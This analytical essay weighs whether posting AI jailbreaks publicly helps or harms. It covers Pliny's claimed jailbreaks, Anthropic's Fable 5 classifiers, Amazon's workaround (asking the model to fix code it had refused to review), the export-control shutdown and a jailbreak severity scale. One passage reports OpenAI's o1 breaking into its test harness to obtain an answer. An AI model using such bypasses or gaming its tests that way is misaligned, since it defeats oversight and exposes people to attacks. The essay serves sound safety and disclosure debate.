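The Godmode case is weaker evidence of useful pressure. OpenAI removed Pliny's customised chatbot within hours, which shows that it was watching, but not that it fixed the underlying weakness. Anthropic's 2025 contest offered no prize money at first, and Pliny saw little reason to start again after an interface bug. After 48 hours, Anthropic offered $10,000, or $20,000 for a universal jailbreak, but this changed only the terms of the contest and left the classifiers as they were.

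The best-measured safeguard improvement discussed here came from Anthropic's classifiers, which Anthropic tested mainly by inviting attacks. Before the public contest, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000, according to figures quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). None found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Published jailbreaks also helped, because Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on imitations of known attacks, but they could have supplied those examples without embarrassing the company.

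Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the target. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. I would put more weight on this objection than on the prize money, because defining failure lets a company decide when it has to admit failure. People who post jailbreaks independently don't have to accept the company's definition, which is an advantage of working outside its programme.

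If refusal training adds only narrow patches, as Yudkowsky suspected, a fix may block one prompt but not its variations. Metacast's *IM 849*, a summary of a December 2025 podcast with Pliny, says that many techniques Pliny has released stay effective for months and that old methods, or small variations on them, work on new models. The summary offers no tests to support this. If it is right, public jailbreaks have embarrassed companies and given them examples, but the companies still haven't repaired the weakness, while everyone else has had a working method.

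In 2026, while Fable 5 was unavailable, Willison also asked whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attacks that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* had described three years earlier. He thought the classifiers looked relevant, though they block attacks without fixing the model.

One reply in the 2022 discussion predicted that when people used AI for hacking, the public would call it misuse, and the proposed solution would be for companies to run the models themselves and monitor customers for abuse. Companies have since built much of what it described. This may well be the right response to misuse, but it won't satisfy anyone who hoped jailbreaks would push companies to give models better values. Pliny didn't ask for it either. The notes to Latent Space's podcast with Pliny list guardrails under "security theater" and argue that locking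 models down is futile while open-source ones are close behind.

### The cost of overclaiming

Christiano also corrected Yudkowsky because he didn't want a bad argument about ChatGPT to discredit the fear of an AI catastrophe. People at OpenAI knew what they had and hadn't tested, so if a prominent critic described this wrongly, they would probably conclude that his fears of catastrophe were just as badly grounded. Christiano shared much of the fear, and wrote in the same comment that AI companies were on track to run a large risk of catastrophic misalignment. Another commenter said more bluntly that if critics get the factual questions wrong, people inside OpenAI can easily dismiss everything else they say.

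Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, still takes this risk. Its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, which is undated but cites work from 2026, uses jailbreaks to argue that a friendly persona is no sign of underlying friendliness. It states that "with just a few words, all AIs to date can be 'jailbroken'", often within hours of release. The memo gives no source for this claim, though it does for most of the points around it.

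The claim about hours fits Pliny's record. The claim about a few words is overstated for a model behind classifiers, as Anthropic's public contest showed. MIRI could reply that it meant the model without classifiers, or that copying a finished prompt takes no skill. But the sentence doesn't make either distinction, and a researcher who has worked on classifiers would notice.

The memo has better evidence than jailbreaks for its main claim. In one of OpenAI's security tests, the server that the o1 model was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 broke into the software running the test and got the answer from there. Nobody had tricked it into doing so. MIRI could delete the sentence about jailbreaks without weakening the memo much, or keep it and add how long the attackers needed.

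## Does the case for public jailbreaking survive once models are dangerous?

When Pliny jailbroke GPT-4o in 2024, readers gained little that they could not have found with a search engine. In those years, jailbreakers got used to posting a working method on release day, and Mowshowitz eventually told his readers to assume that this would happen every time. The worry is that these habits will continue after jailbreaks become dangerous. If a later model can give real uplift (an ability to do harm that other available tools don't give) to a hacker or someone trying to make a biological weapon, a release-day post would pass that ability to everyone who read it. The people posting and applauding might not notice that anything had changed.

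No well-known writer on LessWrong or the EA Forum appears to have argued for this worry at length. One participant in a discussion of Claude Fable 5 among effective altruists came close, saying that ordinary users were more likely to engineer better jailbreaks than to help with alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, also came close, but his concern was with companies. After defending Anthropic for calling a jailbreak harmless, he warned that a company would probably say the same thing one day and be badly wrong.

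The usual reply is that criminals and spies will look for jailbreaks whether or not anyone posts them, and that a weakness only attackers know about is the worst kind. The first claim is hard to dispute. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says it expects motivated attackers because some of them could make money from the model's hacking skills. For the second claim, Anthropic appeals to a long-held view in computer security that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

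But responsible disclosure usually means telling the maker first and allowing time for a fix, so the comparison supports reporting jailbreaks more than posting them. A posted jailbreak may also stay useful longer than a posted software flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

Posting a jailbreak does have one advantage over reporting it privately, because other testers can reuse the method. Before Fable 5's launch, an outside partner sent it harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques. According to Anthropic, Fable complied with none of the requests. The test covered only single messages, but it suggests old public jailbreaks are of little use against a well-defended model.

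### Pliny's claim against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers. Anthropic tuned them to block too much rather than too little, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days to detect attacks visible only across many requests.

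In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic defended this arrangement as defence in depth, meant to make each jailbreak either narrow or require a lot of resources, and to detect successful ones quickly. If that works, a complete attack takes many attempts, and each one leaves a record. But monitoring often detects a jailbreak only after it has succeeded. Anthropic can then close the attacker's account, but it can't take back a working exploit.

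Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" the model with a prompting method that involved multiple agents. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny's screenshots covered cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

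Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information anyone could find. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

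The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak. If it is anything that gets a model past its trained refusals, Pliny probably had one, and Anthropic more or less conceded this. Anthropic used the word only for attacks that get past the classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Its point about outputs from another model is plausible, since Fable passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and a screenshot might not show the handover. But Anthropic was judging its own product from records that outsiders can't see. The security writer Bruce Schneier took the other side in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", which Pliny's screenshots don't establish.

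### Amazon's finding and the export controls

Pliny's posts did not lead the government to act. Researchers at Amazon had separately found a way around one of Fable's restrictions, and Amazon told administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials, according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quoted.

Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models. A senior White House official said the administration had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not agree to withdraw Fable.

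The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and applied export controls, the rules that govern which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

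Anthropic had already shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers gave Fable open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when asked. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought these were ordinary defensive requests and that the order was misguided.

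Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same process, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But the technique did not unlock what made Mythos notable, its ability to find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack on its own.

Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do the same, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable had found. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

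Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, so she was not a fully independent judge. But Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that he had seen nobody claim her description was wrong. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter against the controls, though this is weaker support than it looks, because Moussouris said her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the fix but right about its effect on defenders, because the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On 2 July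 she published a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

Amazon's private report therefore had a much greater effect than Pliny's public one. It contributed to a worldwide shutdown and a new safeguard within three weeks, although the safeguard blocks something that Anthropic considered harmless. But because the report was private, almost everyone spent days arguing about a paper they couldn't read. If Amazon had published its test code and method, anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could have checked whether Fable added anything beyond what that model could do.

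### Does it matter if nobody was hurt?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, issued a statement that appeared to make the administration's case, and Mowshowitz answered it point by point in *The Once And Future Fable*. Sacks argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities get them. Because Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had asked for regulation, Sacks held that it was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small", and could hardly call this one minor.

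Mowshowitz replied that nobody can build a usable language model with no weaknesses to adversarial attack, so a rule that companies must fix every weakness would forbid every useful model. What matters is how severe a weakness is, which for him depends on uplift. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, so if Amazon's finding made Fable too dangerous to offer, the government should have acted against GPT-5.5 as well. He thought Anthropic could easily block one technique but could never promise that nobody would find another like it.

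Mowshowitz also described the best objection to his view, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the important fact is that the bear got out. He said he would accept this argument about many near misses in AI safety, but that nothing had gone wrong here, because fixing code is what Fable is supposed to do.

That answer is too strong. Fable had refused to review the same code, and Anthropic later explained that its classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Amazon had got past the block on requests in this margin, and the dispute was about whether the safeguards against harmful requests would have held.

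Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that would help to answer this:

1. Choose valuable real-world code with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Have someone who doesn't know where the flaw is try to exploit the code using Fable and Amazon's technique.
3. Have others try with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and compare the results.

If the people using Fable do better, the technique provides uplift. This would be a harder test than the one Anthropic reported, which compared the models on the flaws in Amazon's paper. That comparison shows that those particular answers gave an attacker nothing new, but not what the technique would have produced on code that only Mythos can break, which is what someone worried about dangerous models wants to know. But Mowshowitz's experiment needs a dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed, so only a developer, a government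 or a trusted partner could responsibly run it.

His test also handles another objection to Anthropic's position, that an attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. Someone who wants to break into one hospital needs one working exploit, so a jailbreak that works for nothing else would be enough. Anthropic repeatedly said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which is more reassuring about attacks at scale than about a single serious attack.

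Mowshowitz thought the government's demand was nonsense, but he said Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and argued afterwards. One reason was that refusing had made things worse. He also wanted to establish that companies withdraw a model when the government raises a security concern, because a later request might be justified. He made an exception for cases where officials plainly knew there was no jailbreak and were using the claim as a pretext.

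This seems the right attitude to near misses in general. A company has an obvious interest in believing that a jailbreak is harmless, and a short withdrawal does little harm compared with being wrong about a model like Mythos. Withdrawals would do much more harm if officials could demand them without giving reasons, which is why Anthropic wanted a process set out in law.

In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Yudkowsky said he couldn't yet tell whether the shutdown would turn out well or badly. He disliked that it was selective, but thought it undermined the belief that no government would ever dare give AI companies orders.

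### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points for four things:

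- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who has the method needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of its points sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if a narrow or unreliable method has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic therefore accepts that a jailbreak can be serious without being universal.

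Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0 under Anthropic's tests. It would score badly on discoverability, because any programmer might make the request that succeeded. The CJS-0 rating depends entirely on the claim that other models could do the same.

The scale also suggests when posting a jailbreak is acceptable. A method can score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score once it is public, so publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe. This matters only if the capability gain is above zero. On this reasoning, Pliny's posts about GPT-4o did little harm, but posting a method that gets Mythos-level hacking out of Fable would be reckless, at least until Anthropic had blocked it. People who post jailbreaks can partly check for a capability gain by first putting the same requests to other public models. They would still need expertise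 to judge the answers, because a frightening paragraph doesn't by itself show a capability gain.

When danger is measured against existing tools, a jailbreak's score can fall even as attackers become more capable. Anthropic's own example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have scored highly, but one that finds it today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects it. That score fell because defenders caught up, but a score would also fall if a rival released an equally dangerous model with poor safeguards. Each company could then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model added nothing, while attackers became steadily more capable. The earlier worry about habits would then apply to the people scoring jailbreaks, who would themselves be getting used to the danger.

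### How well do the safeguards hold up?

The case for posting jailbreaks also depends on whether other testers would find the serious ones first. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they report, and it produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers in over 1,000 hours. A search of that length could easily miss one. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, about 3,700 hours of attacks produced one universal jailbreak. At that rate, a 1,000-hour search would find none about three times in four, even if the new safeguards were no better. This is only a rough guide because the systems and attackers were different. Anthropic later said that all the testing before launch, including work by governments and private firms, came to thousands of hours.

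The British AI Security Institute (AISI) got further. Anthropic's launch announcement said AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing period. AISI took a few hours to get the new model to answer a single offensive request, and two days to extend the method to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. At the end of June, Anthropic was still reporting that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

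AISI had already found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. It had rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, and OpenAI was offering a version to the public. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI was unable to check the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

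The best-defended models now take longer to jailbreak. AISI researcher Davies (2025) said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between some models six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two such models. The improvement is uneven. Davies reported that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and Davies credited the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

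Seven hours of work is a real obstacle to a casual user but a minor one to a criminal gang. A posted method spares the next person most of that time, so publishing one becomes more harmful as safeguards improve.

The strongest argument for public jailbreaking may then be that official testers can lose their access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes Anthropic's reported decision to keep a later model from AISI. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations. If AISI can't test a model before its release, more of the testing falls to people who can attack only the released product and have no duty to tell the developer first.
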